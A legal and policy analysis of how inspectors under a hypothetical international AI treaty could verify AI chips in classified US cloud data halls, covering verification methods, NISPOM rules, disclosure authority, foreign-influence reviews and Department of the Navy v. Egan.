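# Treaty inspection of classified cloud computing: the barriers in US security and export law, and how access could be arranged

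## What an inspector would ask of a cloud provider, and which parts of a data center are classified

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent computing power to the US military and intelligence agencies and to ordinary businesses. Some of the government's work involves classified information, which the US government has formally decided to protect against unauthorized disclosure. The companies process this information in classified halls, which are rooms or buildings in their data centers that are cut off from the commercial halls. Researchers have proposed international agreements on AI under which inspectors would visit data centers and check what the AI chips there are doing. No AI treaty gives inspectors that right today. If one did, it would conflict with US secrecy and export law when inspectors sought to enter the classified halls.

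Suppose an inspectorate, the international body or foreign government team that carries out treaty inspections, is on the second day of a visit to a large American data center campus. The host team (the government and company staff who prepare the site and escort the inspectors) has shown them the commercial halls, where the racks matched the provider's declaration. The next door has a combination lock and an alarm panel, and the declaration lists 28,800 AI chips behind it. The operator with the inspectors knows the combination, and her company wants the visit to go well, but she is not allowed to open the door. The information inside belongs to a government agency, the company holds it on conditions it cannot waive, and nobody on the site has the authority to show it to a foreigner. The inspectors therefore record the declared number of chips without checking it.

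### What inspectors would check

Two studies describe what such inspectors would do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model's tests are genuine. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a state declares what its large computing sites are doing, and verifiers check that the declared uses obey the rules and look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers. That paper covers projects that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. Both studies are research proposals, so what follows applies them to classified halls and does not describe any existing regime.

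The simplest check is to count the chips. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, inspectors visit a data center to do this and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Inspectors also need to know the type of chip, because an agreement would have to specify which ones it treats as AI chips. If a hall is closed to inspectors, they cannot count the chips inside it, and their counts in the commercial halls become harder to interpret because equipment can move between the two. When a chip disappears from a commercial hall, inspectors cannot tell whether it went to the closed hall or to a secret site.

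If an inspectorate records serial numbers as well as counting chips, it can tell whether a chip is the same one it saw last year and trace each chip back to the factory. This matters because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, locating chips by physical inspection requires preventing chip smuggling. Although the serial number of a commercially sold chip is not ordinarily secret, a list that ties 28,800 serial numbers to one agency's hall may well be, since it shows how many chips the agency bought and where it put them.

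An inspector would also ask about network links. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange gradients, the numerical corrections that the model learns from. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest capping the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a link to the outside that is fast enough only for a chatbot's text, not for gradients. Baker and colleagues would go further and attach network taps, devices that intercept the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. A classified hall should do well under the data cap, because it has no link to the commercial halls and could not join them in a training run, but an inspector would have to see the cabling to confirm this. Taps would be harder to arrange, because it is hard to imagine an agency accepting, on a classified network, a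 device that a rival government has helped to vet.

Measuring power draw depends less on entering the room than any other check, because electricity often reaches a hall through equipment outside it. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and similar sensors to estimate a site's total computing, then checking whether the declared jobs account for it. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that inspectors could identify the kind of work from power alone if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive them, though they think it could become feasible with temporary access to the code. The concern for a classified hall is that hourly readings would also show when an intelligence agency is unusually busy.

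The most informative check, which Scher and Thiergart describe as compute accounting, covers records of what the chips ran. The data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities, and a verifier confirms the entries, for instance by rerunning part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust not to leak. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.) In a classified hall, the registry is likely to be classified, along with the code and data needed for the rerun. A verifier without access to them could not account for any of the hall's chip-hours.

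Secrecy obstructs interviews too. Baker and colleagues count staff interviews and whistleblower programs among their six layers of verification and consider them the closest to ready, but people who work in classified halls have signed agreements not to disclose what they learn there.

Better instruments might one day let inspectors stay outside, but most of them do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect evaders to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for missing technology. That is sensible for a commercial hall, but the operator of a classified hall cannot give inspectors physical access.

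### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The US classifies information at three levels, according to the expected harm from a leak. Information is Confidential if a leak could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Some intelligence is also restricted as sensitive compartmented information, which only people admitted to a particular compartment may see. Agencies keep it in accredited spaces called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs.

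A company cannot take on classified work until it holds a facility clearance, the government's determination that it may have access to classified information. A cloud company with one is called a cleared provider. Despite its name, a facility clearance is a judgment about the company and its owners and managers. The government approves the room separately, through accreditation, and the computer system in it through authorization. A classified data hall therefore depends on three government decisions, and an inspector's visit could in principle put any of them at risk.

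Employees need clearances of their own, which the government grants after a background investigation. Under the industrial security rules, only US citizens are eligible. In rare cases, a non-citizen with a special skill can receive a limited access authorization, which does not extend to Top Secret. An inspector from a foreign government could not ordinarily get a clearance.

Besides a clearance, a visitor must have a need-to-know, meaning that someone with authority over the information has determined that the visitor requires it for a lawful and authorized government task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on one agency's systems has no right to enter another agency's hall. Need-to-know is awkward for treaty inspection because an inspector's purpose is to check things that the host did not choose to show, while the rule obliges the host to decide in advance what each visitor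 may see.

Classification covers much less than the whole data center. The cooling plant, loading dock, electrical substation and commercial halls are normally unclassified, even if the company guards them as trade secrets. Inside a classified hall, the data and the storage drives that hold it are classified, and an AI model trained on that data may be too. The racks and chips are often the same products that the company installs next door, and their design does not become secret because an agency rents them. However, their presence in the hall may be secret, including how many there are, how they are arranged, which customer they serve and what they are connected to. The contracting agency, the government body whose classified contract the provider performs, decides this in its guidance. Two agencies may decide differently, so neither an outsider nor the provider can assume that a rack count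 is safe to disclose.

### The four types of cloud region

Providers sell computing by region, a group of data centers that they run as one unit. Four types matter here.

A commercial region serves any paying customer and connects to the public internet. Providers publish its general location but usually not its street address, and they staff it under their own hiring and access rules.

An unclassified government region handles sensitive but unclassified government work, including work with export-controlled data. Amazon calls its version GovCloud and says that US citizens operate it on US soil. Microsoft describes Azure Government as physically separate from its commercial cloud and promises screened US personnel. These regions still have internet connections. The rules on classified information would not apply to a foreign inspector's visit to such a region, but export law might.

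Amazon and Microsoft both sell Secret cloud regions for work up to the Secret level, and describe them as isolated from the internet and from their commercial clouds. Customers connect through the government's classified networks. Cleared US citizens run the equipment, and the companies do not publish the sites' addresses.

Top Secret regions follow the same pattern, but with higher clearances and a separate, more restricted government network. Much of their work comes from intelligence agencies, so the rules for SCIFs often apply in addition to the ordinary ones.

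The cloud provider does not always control the building. Google, for example, supplies an air-gapped package of hardware and software that works without any connection to Google, and a customer can install it on its own premises. If the customer is an agency that does this, the agency controls access to the building, so an inspector would need to ask the agency rather than Google.

### An invented campus

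The invented campus below shows how much computing could be hidden in halls that inspectors cannot enter. Real providers may keep these types of hall on separate sites, and they do not publish rack counts for their classified regions.

| Hall | Racks | AI chips (72 per rack) | Network | Who may enter without an escort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1,200 | 86,400 | Public internet | Staff with the provider's approval |
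| Unclassified government | 100 | 7,200 | Internet, with restricted access | Screened US personnel |
| Secret | 400 | 28,800 | Government Secret network | US citizens with a Secret clearance or higher, and need-to-know |
| Top Secret | 50 | 3,600 | Government Top Secret network | US citizens with a Top Secret clearance, need-to-know and any compartment access required |
| **Total** | **1,750** | **126,000** | | |

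The two classified halls hold 32,400 chips, about 26 percent of the campus. An inspectorate that sees everything else can account for the other 93,600. Whether that is enough depends on what the chips in the classified halls could do.

Over 90 days, 32,400 chips provide about 70 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a round figure assumed here, the two classified halls together could carry out about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that period. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the halls could perform about 25 times that number.

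The Top Secret hall is large enough to matter. On the same assumption, its 3,600 chips would need about 32 days to reach 10^25 operations. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. An air gap would make it much harder for the hall's chips to work with chips outside, but inspectors could rely on it only if they could confirm it. An exemption for classified halls would therefore be large enough to hide a violation, and the other parties to an agreement would know that, although nothing here suggests that an agency would use its hall to break the agreement.

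### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but they have not announced any agreement that provides for inspections. At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

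President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the commitment appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). In the Chinese account, relayed in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Much of the evidence needed to verify a rule about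 military decisions would be in classified halls.

The outlook for a treaty is poor. At the same round of meetings in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Three days before the leaders met, the US government also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms rent.

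There is some movement in the other direction. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that by early December the two militaries had held several rounds of talks on avoiding dangerous encounters, and the presidents were days away from a fourth meeting within the year. But even the modest incident channel would involve sensitive information. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect that information. An inspection regime would require far more access, so the two sides would need to agree on how to protect sensitive information before signing it.

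### The four layers of law at the door

Industrial security law, chiefly a federal regulation called the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), forbids a cleared provider to give classified information to anyone the government has not authorized to receive it. Rules on disclosure authority determine which officials may decide to share specified classified information with a foreign government or an international body. Under intelligence accreditation rules, the government's approval of a SCIF depends on control over who and what enters it, so a visit can put the facility's continued use in doubt. Under export control law, revealing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as a release. Letting that person look at equipment can be enough, even in a hall that contains nothing classified.

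## What the industrial security rules forbid a cleared provider to do

The operator's contract is the first thing that stops it from opening the Secret hall to treaty inspectors. When an agency awards work that requires classified information, it includes a security clause that requires the company to follow the NISPOM. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that made the manual a federal regulation, describes two further documents. DD Form 254, part of the contract, identifies what the agency treats as classified in that job. In DD Form 441, the company agrees with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) to follow the rules and accept inspections, and either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

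DCSA does this work for the Department of Defense, one of the five oversight agencies the regulation calls "cognizant security agencies". The others are the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) gives them as amended to July 2026.

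Suppose one of the inspectors at the door works for another treaty party's government and wants to count the 400 racks inside.

### When a walk through the hall counts as access

Section 117.3 defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so a visitor can have access without learning anything. An inspector who walks past a screen showing classified data has had access to it even if he did not look at the screen.

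Paragraph 117.2(a)(4) applies the rules even to work that requires no knowledge of classified information, if reasonable physical measures cannot stop people from seeing or hearing such information. An electrician who repairs the lights in the hall is an obvious case, and an inspector who only wants to count racks is in much the same position. Strictly, 117.2(a)(4) determines when the rules apply to the provider's contract, while whether the visitor has had access depends on the definition of access.

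Under the definition, an inspector has no access if blank screens, covers and a fixed route remove the opportunity to learn anything classified. The visit is then not a "classified visit", since 117.3 reserves that term for visits in which the visitor is likely to need classified information. But this works only if what the inspector came to see is unclassified. Whether the simplest treaty check, counting racks, is feasible may therefore depend on what the agency classifies in the guidance that comes with a DD Form 254. Covers may be enough if the guidance classifies only the data, but they cannot help if it classifies the number of racks.

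Unclassified facts can also reveal a secret when combined. The Defense Investigative Service's *Industrial Security Letter* (1996), which interpreted an earlier version of the manual, warned that uncontrolled access to unclassified information can reveal classified details "through compilation". An inspector who noted the rack count, the cooling load and the size of the power feed might work out something that none of them shows alone.

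If the visit does involve classified information, the inspector must need to know it, and paragraph 117.16(a)(2) leaves that decision to the person who will disclose it, possibly the operator herself. The NISPOM ties need-to-know to work on a classified contract or program, and on an ordinary reading a treaty inspector works on neither.

Under 117.16(a)(3), US government inspectors, investigators and auditors may visit a cleared provider on official business if they show their credentials. The oversight agency can also review the provider's security without notice and examine every area the provider controls, and the provider must take part in these reviews to keep its clearance. US officials therefore already inspect classified halls, but the rules give foreign officials no comparable right of entry.

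### The default ban on disclosure to foreigners

Under 117.15(h)(5), a provider may not disclose classified information to a foreign person unless the contract specifies the disclosure and the agency with jurisdiction over the information has authorized the release in writing. That agency is not always the customer. The National Security Agency decides for communications security material, the Director of National Intelligence for sensitive compartmented information, and the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons data. If an Army hall contains classified encryption equipment, for example, the Army's permission would not cover that equipment.

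Paragraph 117.19(b)(3) is broader, because it covers all non-public government information, classified or not. The provider may disclose such information to a foreign person only as the contract specifies. Today's cloud contracts are unlikely to mention treaty inspectors, so a provider would have to withhold from them even an unclassified maintenance schedule that the agency had written but not published.

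The rules are less clear about what counts as the government's information, since 117.3 does not define the phrase. The electricity bill for the whole campus looks like the company's own business record. A meter reading for a hall that one agency rents is harder to categorize, because the meter belongs to the company but the reading shows how busy the agency is. The publicity rule in 117.15(h)(8) suggests how an agency might decide. It usually lets a contractor announce the total value of a classified contract, but not if the figure would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area or classified quantities of certain weapons and equipment. The number of AI chips in a hall could reveal similar information.

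Signing a treaty would not by itself lift the ban. Before a contractor discloses classified information under an international agreement, 117.19(b)(3)(iv) requires disclosure guidance and security arrangements as well as signatures. The bilateral security agreements that the United States has with many governments set standards for protecting shared information but do not authorize anyone to share it. The provider also cannot reuse guidance from an earlier contract unless the contracting agency or the export licensing authority allows it in writing. If six agencies use the same hall under separate contracts, the provider may need six sets of guidance before an inspector can enter.

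These rules would also apply to an international inspectorate. The NISPOM's definition of a "foreign interest" covers foreign governments, their representatives, companies organized under foreign law and anyone who is not a US citizen or national. It does not mention international organizations, but most of an inspectorate's staff would individually count as foreign interests. An American on the team would not count as one, but she would still need a clearance and a need-to-know, and she could not tell her colleagues what she had seen.

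All these prohibitions bind the company, and 117.2(b)(1) leaves the government's own power to grant access intact.

### A visit request, step by step

An inspector who wants to make a classified visit must apply through his own government rather than to the provider. Under 117.19(e)(3), that government's security authorities submit the request to the US government, normally through their embassy, and the State Department may have to authorize it. The procedure does not provide for an international inspectorate to apply in its own name. If each inspector had to go through his national government, that government would learn which site the inspectorate had chosen and could delay the request.

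The procedure is also a poor fit for short-notice inspections. The NISPOM has an emergency visit category for American contractors traveling abroad but not for foreigners coming to the United States, and 117.19(e)(3) sets no deadline for the government's answer.

The responsible agency can answer a visit request in three ways. If it approves the visit, its notice specifies the level and scope of the information that the provider may disclose, along with any limits. The visit then needs the provider's consent. A company should be able to refuse a business visitor, but in a treaty inspection this rule would let it block an entry that the United States had promised. An approval can also cover other divisions and subsidiaries of the same corporate family, for the same purpose and within the same limits, so inspectors tracing a missing rack to another of the provider's sites might not need a new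 request.

If the agency denies the request, it tells the requesting government and the provider why. The provider may still receive the visitor, but may disclose only information in the public domain. In practice the inspector would be limited to a conference room and the company's published material, and could not count the racks, because their number is not public.

The agency can also decline to decide, which it does when a visit does not support a US government program. The visit can still go ahead if the provider has an export authorization for the information and has been told that the visitor's government has given a security assurance for the visitor. It is unclear whether a treaty inspection would count as supporting a government program. If the United States had joined the treaty, there would be a good case that complying with it was government business, but the agency running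 the classified contract might not see it as part of its own program. If the agency declined to decide, the provider would have to seek the export authorization itself, and the conditions in 117.15(h)(5) would still apply.

Once inside, the inspector may not take custody of classified material, under 117.19(e)(4)(ii). He would therefore have to leave behind a photograph, a log extract or a notebook page with a classified rack count. With the oversight agency's approval, the provider could lend him a locked container. To store his own government's classified papers in it, he would need the agency's prior written consent, and the agency would have to be able to inspect and inventory the contents, which an inspectorate might well find unacceptable.

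A separate rule would cover inspectors who stayed on site for months. It allows extended visits only when they are essential under a contract or a government agreement, and a treaty could presumably serve as that agreement. The provider would have to notify the oversight agency in advance and would usually need a technology control plan, a set of written procedures for keeping foreign nationals away from information they are not authorized to have.

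### The duty not to explain the limits

Paragraph 117.19(e)(4)(i)(B) forbids the provider from telling a foreign visitor how much access the government has authorized or what limits it has imposed. The regulation gives no reason, but the concern is presumably that a list of limits would show the visitor where the sensitive things are.

This rule is hard to reconcile with an inspection in which the host must explain its refusals. Suppose the inspector is allowed into the hall, counts 380 racks and reaches a curtain. He asks the operator what is behind it and why he cannot look. If she answers that the government has not approved his access to that aisle, she breaks the rule. If she says nothing, he cannot tell a lawful restriction from an attempt to hide 20 racks, and he will report it as unresolved.

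The conflict is limited because the rule binds only the contractor. When a US agency denies a visit, the agency itself must give the foreign government its reason, so the regulation does not treat such reasons as inherently secret. A government official on the host team could explain why the curtain is there, and the operator could refer questions about it to that official. The official, rather than the operator, would also have to hand over any inspection plan that listed the covered racks.

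This arrangement would still not require a reason for the curtain, because the duty to give one applies when the agency denies a request, and the curtain is a limit within a request that it approved. If the parties wanted explanations for such limits, the treaty would have to require them, and the official would have to give them without revealing anything classified, possibly including the name of the agency behind the curtain.

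The provider could also ask for a waiver of its duty of silence. Under 117.7(n), it would explain in writing why complying is impractical, propose other safeguards and say how long the waiver should last. It could not act on the waiver until the oversight agency approved it. For a program of repeated inspections, the provider would have one more approval to obtain and keep current.

### What the provider must report

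An inspection could trigger several reports, some of them about the inspectors.

| Event | What the provider must do | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector tries to draw information out of a cleared employee | Report a suspicious contact to the oversight agency | 117.8(c)(2) |
| The provider learns of possible espionage | Report promptly in writing to the FBI and send the oversight agency a copy | 117.8(b) |
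| The inspectorate negotiates a contract directly with the provider that may involve classified disclosures | Report the negotiation to the oversight agency | 117.8(c)(12) |
| An inspector sees a classified screen by accident | Begin an inquiry immediately, report a confirmed or suspected compromise promptly, and later name those responsible | 117.8(d) |
| An inspection arrangement materially changes the provider's earlier answers about foreign influence | Submit an updated Standard Form 328, the certificate on foreign interests | 117.8(c)(7)(v) |

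The first of these would cause the most trouble. It covers efforts by anyone, of any nationality, to elicit information from a cleared employee. Read literally, that includes treaty interviews, so the provider would have to file a counterintelligence report on any inspector who conducted one. A sensible oversight agency would exempt questions that the US government had approved in advance, but a provider would want that exemption in writing. Cleared employees must also report certain foreign contacts themselves, according to the Department of Defense, so an escort who spent weeks with the same inspectors might have to report them too.

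### Treaty devices and system authorization

A monitoring device might change the computer system, unlike a visitor who walks through the hall and touches nothing. Under 117.18(e)(6), the oversight agency must authorize a system before the provider can process classified information on it, and the agency bases that decision on a written description of the system and its safeguards. Paragraph 117.18(b)(6) requires the provider to identify security-relevant changes that may require a new authorization.

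The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose would almost certainly be such a change. The provider's security manager must certify that the system continues to work as the security plan describes, and could not do so if someone had added an undocumented tap. A power meter on a feed outside the hall is a much easier case, because it may fall outside the authorized system.

The rules could also keep inspectors from seeing records of what the chips ran. Paragraph 117.18(b)(4) calls for procedures that restrict automated logs of user activity to privileged users, the people trusted with the system's security functions. The registry of jobs that inspectors would need for compute accounting is not quite the same as these logs, but a provider might well compile it from them.

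### What a breach would cost

Under the NISPOM, a failure to follow the rules is a security violation if it "reasonably could result" in the loss or compromise of classified information. An operator who let the inspector in without authority could commit a violation even if the inspector learned nothing. The provider must have a graduated scale of discipline for such cases, and its final report on the violation must state whether the employee deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent or has shown a pattern of poor judgment. Security briefings also warn employees that unauthorized disclosure can have criminal and civil consequences.

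For the company, the main risk is to its clearance. The oversight agency can invalidate the clearance under 117.9(o), which bars the provider from bidding for or winning new classified contracts and lets it continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees. Under 117.9(n), the oversight agency can revoke the clearance if the provider is unable or unwilling to protect classified information or comply with the rules. The provider must then return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed, which for a cloud company would mean emptying its classified halls. One careless escort is unlikely to lead to revocation. A company that admitted inspectors on principle, against its agency's instructions, would be in much greater danger because it would have shown that it was unwilling to comply.

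### Could inspection rights count as foreign influence?

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot keep its clearance unless it has addressed the FOCI to the government's satisfaction. Under 117.11(a)(1), the oversight agency considers whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide issues affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. A foreign government's power counts even if the government has not used it, whether it comes from ownership, contracts or "other means". Section 117.11 does not mention treaty inspectors, so one can argue either way about whether the section covers them.

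The argument that inspection rights count relies on the breadth of "other means". An inspectorate might be able to demand entry on a particular day, forbid the provider to move racks during a count or make it rerun a job. Each of these powers would let it decide something about the company's operations without owning shares. Permanent devices go further, because they remain after the inspectors leave. A tap could carry information out of the hall, and a device that shut down chips when it detected a forbidden training run could interrupt an agency's work. The oversight agency would also consider the factors in 117.11(b), which include the sensitivity of the information and any record of espionage against US targets. A device that the Chinese government had helped to design would probably do badly on both.

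The counterargument is that FOCI concerns who runs the company. The stated purpose of section 117.11 is to prevent foreign firms from undermining US security to gain unauthorized access, and its remedies are largely corporate, such as board resolutions, independent directors and the repayment of problem debt. An inspector who counts racks does not run the company, and if US officials decide on each request and can refuse entry, the US government keeps the power to direct operations. The inspectors' rights would also come from a treaty that the United States had chosen to join, so it would be odd for a US agency to treat those rights as foreign control of the company.

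For visits, the second argument is more convincing if US officials really can refuse. For devices, the answer should depend on what they can do. A provider-owned meter that only records power gives a foreign government no say in operations. A tap creates a risk of unauthorized access, though US control over its output would reduce that risk. A switch that lets a foreign government turn off 28,800 chips seems plainly to meet the test, because using it would stop the agency's work.

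A FOCI finding would not necessarily end the clearance. When the influence does not come from ownership, 117.11(d)(1) lets the oversight agency accept measures such as changing the agreement with the foreign interest or physically separating the part of the company that does classified work. A classified hall is already physically separate. The clearance can remain in effect while the provider negotiates such measures in good faith, as long as nothing indicates that classified information is at risk. The provider should ask the oversight agency for an interpretation under 117.7(m) before anyone installs a device.

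### The 2026 proposal on unclassified contracts

DCSA currently examines foreign influence only when a contractor needs access to classified information for a classified contract, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). ("DoW" means Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) On 7 May 2026, the department proposed extending these reviews to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. It estimates that the change would affect about 37,740 contractors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Proposes Implementing Rule for FOCI Review Expansion for Unclassified Contracts*.

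The proposal might cover unclassified cloud halls, depending largely on how it treats commercial services. Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026) notes that commercial contracts are not categorically exempt. The law firm Covington says the rule would exclude them unless a senior defense official found a risk to national security, or a potential compromise because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The proposal does not define those terms or specify which official would decide. Much cloud computing is sold as a commercial service, so the rule might or might not cover the invented campus's unclassified government hall, which has 7,200 chips.

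If the rule did apply, treaty devices in that hall would face a broader test than the NISPOM's. A foreign interest's power over a company would count if it might lead to a "potential compromise of sensitive data, systems, or processes", even if no classified information were involved. A power meter in an unclassified hall raises no FOCI question under the current rules, but under the proposal someone could argue that its readings expose a sensitive system. According to Covington, a contractor would have three business days to report a change that may place it under foreign influence, and ten business days to start a plan of action once DCSA notified it of a risk.

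The Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) lists the measure as a proposed rule under DFARS Case 2021-D011 (the DFARS is the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules). The public comment period ended on 6 July 2026. Ward & Berry's *Expanded FOCI Oversight Is Coming* describes the rule as not yet final, and Covington expected a final version later in the year. Anyone planning inspections of unclassified government halls should check whether the final version has appeared and, above all, how it treats commercial services.

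## Who can authorize showing classified information to a foreign inspector

The NISPOM binds the provider but leaves agencies free to give "any individual designated by them" access to classified information under their control. Paragraph 117.2(b)(1), in the eCFR text, refers to several executive orders, the Atomic Energy Act and "applicable disclosure policies" as the source of that power. Which official may use that power depends on whose information is in the hall.

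On the invented campus, the provider's declaration already lists 28,800 AI chips in the Secret hall. If the contracting agency classifies that number, a US official must have approved giving it to the other treaty parties before the inspectors arrived. The visit then confirms the number and discloses anything else the inspector notices in the room.

### The chain of authority below the President

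Executive orders are a President's instructions to the executive branch, and a later President can change or revoke them. Two matter most here. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in 1995, governs who is eligible for access to classified information. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), governs how agencies classify, protect, share and declassify that information.

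Both orders appear to be in force at the end of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees the classification system, applied Executive Order 13526 as current on 17 August in *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026). The July 2026 text of the NISPOM cites both orders as authority, and neither seems to have been replaced by November.

A treaty inspector needs a foreign disclosure decision, by which the United States lets the inspector's government or organization receive specified information. The inspector then receives the information on its behalf. Executive Order 12968 is of little use to the inspector because it deals with people who work for the US government or its contractors.

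Under section 4.1(i)(2) of Executive Order 13526, an agency that holds another agency's classified information may pass it to a foreign government in accordance with statute, the order and its directives, at the direction of the President, or with the originating agency's consent. The section counts an international organization of governments as a "foreign government", so an inspectorate set up by treaty could qualify.

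The need for the originating agency's consent is therefore a serious obstacle for everyone except the President. If the Army put the information in the Secret hall, negotiating the treaty does not give the State Department authority to release it, but the President can direct the release over the Army's objection. Releasing information from a hall with six customers might require six separate consents or a direction from the President.

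Section 4.2(b) of the order also lets an agency head disclose classified information to otherwise ineligible people in an emergency, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A routine inspection, such as a scheduled chip count, would meet neither condition.

### The National Disclosure Policy and its tests

The National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1) sets the detailed rules for military information. The Secretary of Defense issues it with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Energy and the head of central intelligence, according to an older Pentagon handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The interagency National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee administers it.

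The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) turns the policy into instructions for the department. STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems Access* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon security check that still refers to this directive. Under the directive, officials may share classified military information only when there is a "clearly defined benefit to the United States". The official who approves the disclosure must hold delegated authority and represent the part of the department that originated the information, so a Navy official could not approve a count of the Army's server racks.

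An enclosure to the directive contains the main tests for disclosure. The disclosure must be consistent with US foreign policy toward the recipient and with US military security. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The benefit to the United States must at least equal the information's value, and officials must disclose no more than the purpose requires.

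An AI treaty could do well on the benefit test, because the United States would receive chip counts from other countries' military data halls in return for its own. The last test also favors a narrow inspection, since an inspector who needs only a chip count has no reason to receive the job records. The protection test is the hardest to meet, particularly when the inspector comes from a rival country.

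NDP-1 also sets limits by country. It divides military information into eight categories and gives each eligible government a maximum classification level in each. It is unclear which category covers a chip count, because the categories were written for subjects such as military equipment, production and the strength of US forces. The provider also cannot look up a country's level, because the department gives the policy only to disclosure officials who need it.

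A disclosure official cannot approve a disclosure that exceeds the limits without an exception. Within the department, only the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary have original authority to grant exceptions, but the Secretary has also delegated authority to grant them to the interagency committee. In every case, the recipient government must first give a security assurance for the individuals who will receive the information.

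These rules apply well before an inspection. To avoid creating false impressions, the directive requires officials to get approval before proposing anything that could lead to disclosure of classified military information. When the department itself negotiates an agreement, its components must work out what classified information they would have to release, and get authorization, before they talk to foreign representatives. An AI treaty would probably have different negotiators, but they would be wise to do the same, because they might otherwise promise a count that the Army has not agreed to give.

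Disclosing intelligence requires a separate approval from disclosing military information. Guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) excludes military disclosures under NDP-1, and NDP-1's committee deals only with military information. The Top Secret hall could contain both, so a Pentagon approval might cover only part of what an inspector could see.

Bilateral security agreements help meet the protection test but do not oblige the United States to share anything. A government that has signed one typically also promises to use US information only for the agreed purpose and not to pass it to third parties without permission. The restriction on third parties can hinder a treaty inspection, because an ally's inspector could see the hall and then be unable to tell the other treaty parties what he found.

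### What Department of the Navy v. Egan settles

The Supreme Court case usually cited as authority for the President's control over classified information is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine facility in Washington State, largely because of his criminal record, and removed him from his job, which required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Court held 5–3 that the board could not review the reasons for refusing the clearance.

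The Court's reasoning was broader than the dispute. It said the President's authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". On that view, a President does not need a new statute to let an inspector see the chip count.

Egan is weaker support for ignoring a statute. The case concerned a refusal of access to an American and did not involve sharing secrets with a foreign government. The Court was interpreting civil service law and did not strike down any statute. It also limited its deference to the executive to cases where Congress had not acted, writing "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The decision therefore leaves open whether a President could disclose information against a prohibition by Congress.

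Congress has mostly left the President free to decide who can see classified information. A 1994 provision, in the US Code's *Procedures* (2012), requires him to set rules for access. Those rules must require a background investigation before an executive branch employee gets access, but the President may permit exceptions. In January 2025, President Trump granted interim Top Secret clearances to a list of White House staff by a memorandum published in the Federal Register (2025). This shows how quickly a President can grant access, although the recipients were his own staff.

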